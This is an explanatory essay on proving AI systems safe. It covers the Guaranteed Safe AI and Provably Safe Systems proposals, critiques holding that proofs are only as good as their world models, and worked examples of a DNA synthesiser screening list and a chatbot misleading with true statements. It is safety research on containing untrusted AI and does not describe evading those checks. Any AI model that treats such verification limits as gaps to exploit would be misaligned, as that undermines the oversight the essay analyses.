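Some researchers want to use proofs to guarantee that powerful AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published by David Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024, describes the best-known version of this approach. It combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model provides φ, the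 assumptions about the environment in Russell and colleagues' formula. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop the approach.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), with more emphasis on hardware. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time. An untrusted AI system could design such machines if it supplied a proof with each design. People would need to trust only the proof-checking program, which can be small.

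Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing tool for Python programs, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part scheme only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. He regards formal verification as one useful method among many, but would rather work directly on which dangers to expect and why they would or wouldn't arise. Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument from engineering practice. The engineers of a Mars lander could prove that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the craft would land.

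A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the world model. Say that a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million, provided the model is right, and that experts think there is a 1% chance the model is wrong in some important way. Then

P(disaster) ≤ P(model wrong) + 0.000001 = 0.010001

A better proof could reduce the second number to zero, but the limit would still be 1%. Reducing the first number takes experiments or a model that allows for more possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues aim for numerical limits on risk rather than certainty, but a limit from a proof is only as reliable as the number for the model.

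Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to verify. He says engineers need to verify only the programs they choose to build, so it doesn't matter that, as critics sometimes point out, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. He adds that physics and engineering already have good mathematical models of materials, circuits and machines, and he expects AI to make proofs easy to produce.

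The last prediction has held up well for software, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show. However, those proofs rely on a model of a processor, which people know how to write because they design processors. Dickson objected that AI helps much more with proving than with modeling biology or society, and making proofs easier doesn't address that objection.

Hatfield-Dodds objects to replacing general-purpose AI with verified tools because he doubts that hand-designed software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A user can also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry out each answer. A proof about the tool's code wouldn't cover what the tool and robot do together.

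### A physical harm: dangerous DNA

A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA to order. Whether anyone can prove such a machine safe depends on what "safe" means.

Hatfield-Dodds takes the goal to be a proof that whatever the machine makes is harmless to humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. To show how far off such a proof is, Dickson points out that one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. If the specification is "harmless to humans", the critics are clearly right.

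But the example in *Provably Safe Systems* is narrower. An order for DNA is a string of letters, and "never build a sequence that matches an entry on this list" is an exact statement about strings. A designer can put a small program in front of the machinery that builds the DNA and use ordinary software verification to prove that no order gets past the program without being checked against the list. Omohundro's reply works well here because the designer controls everything the proof is about.

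Three assumptions remain. The list has to include the dangerous sequences, and biologists have to judge whether it does. The machinery has to build what the program orders and nothing else. The machine in the laboratory has to be the one that the proof describes. Dickson stresses this last point, because a buyer can check a proof on a laptop but can't easily check every circuit in a machine. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its own secret keys. This would help, but it adds another assumption about the physical world, that the sensors detect all tampering, and someone has to test it by trying to get past them.

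The narrower proof is still useful. A machine that provably refuses everything on a good list is much better than one that refuses nothing, but it shouldn't be described as incapable of harm.

### A social harm: misleading people with true statements

Misinformation is harder to handle this way. In a town of 20,000 people, about 200 die in an ordinary year, or 17 a month. A chatbot writes, "In the month after the vaccination clinic opened, 17 people in the town died." The statement is true, but many readers will conclude that the vaccine caused the deaths.

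A specification that requires every statement to be true, or every figure to come from an official source, would allow this sentence. Banning the sentence would also stop the chatbot from giving the figure to an epidemiologist who asked for it. The harm depends on who reads the sentence and what they already believe, and neither is in the text. Dickson adds that the chatbot's designer can't know where a reply will end up, since a user may post it online or put it in a speech. A proof that a reply misleads nobody would need a world model that includes the minds of the reply's future readers.

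Smith noticed the same boundary in 1985. Telephone companies had good models of their lines and could predict how many calls people would make, but they couldn't model what people would say. Size is only part of the difference. Engineers design telephone lines to be predictable, but nobody can redesign readers to make their reactions easier to verify. Omohundro's reply therefore helps much less here than it does with the synthesiser.

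Designers can still prove narrower properties, for example that the software around the chatbot allows each account at most 50 messages a day, or that it attaches a label to every message. A message limit would slow down a propaganda campaign without requiring a definition of propaganda. But it would also slow down a doctor answering patients' questions about the clinic, and it wouldn't prevent someone from sending a single message about the 17 deaths.
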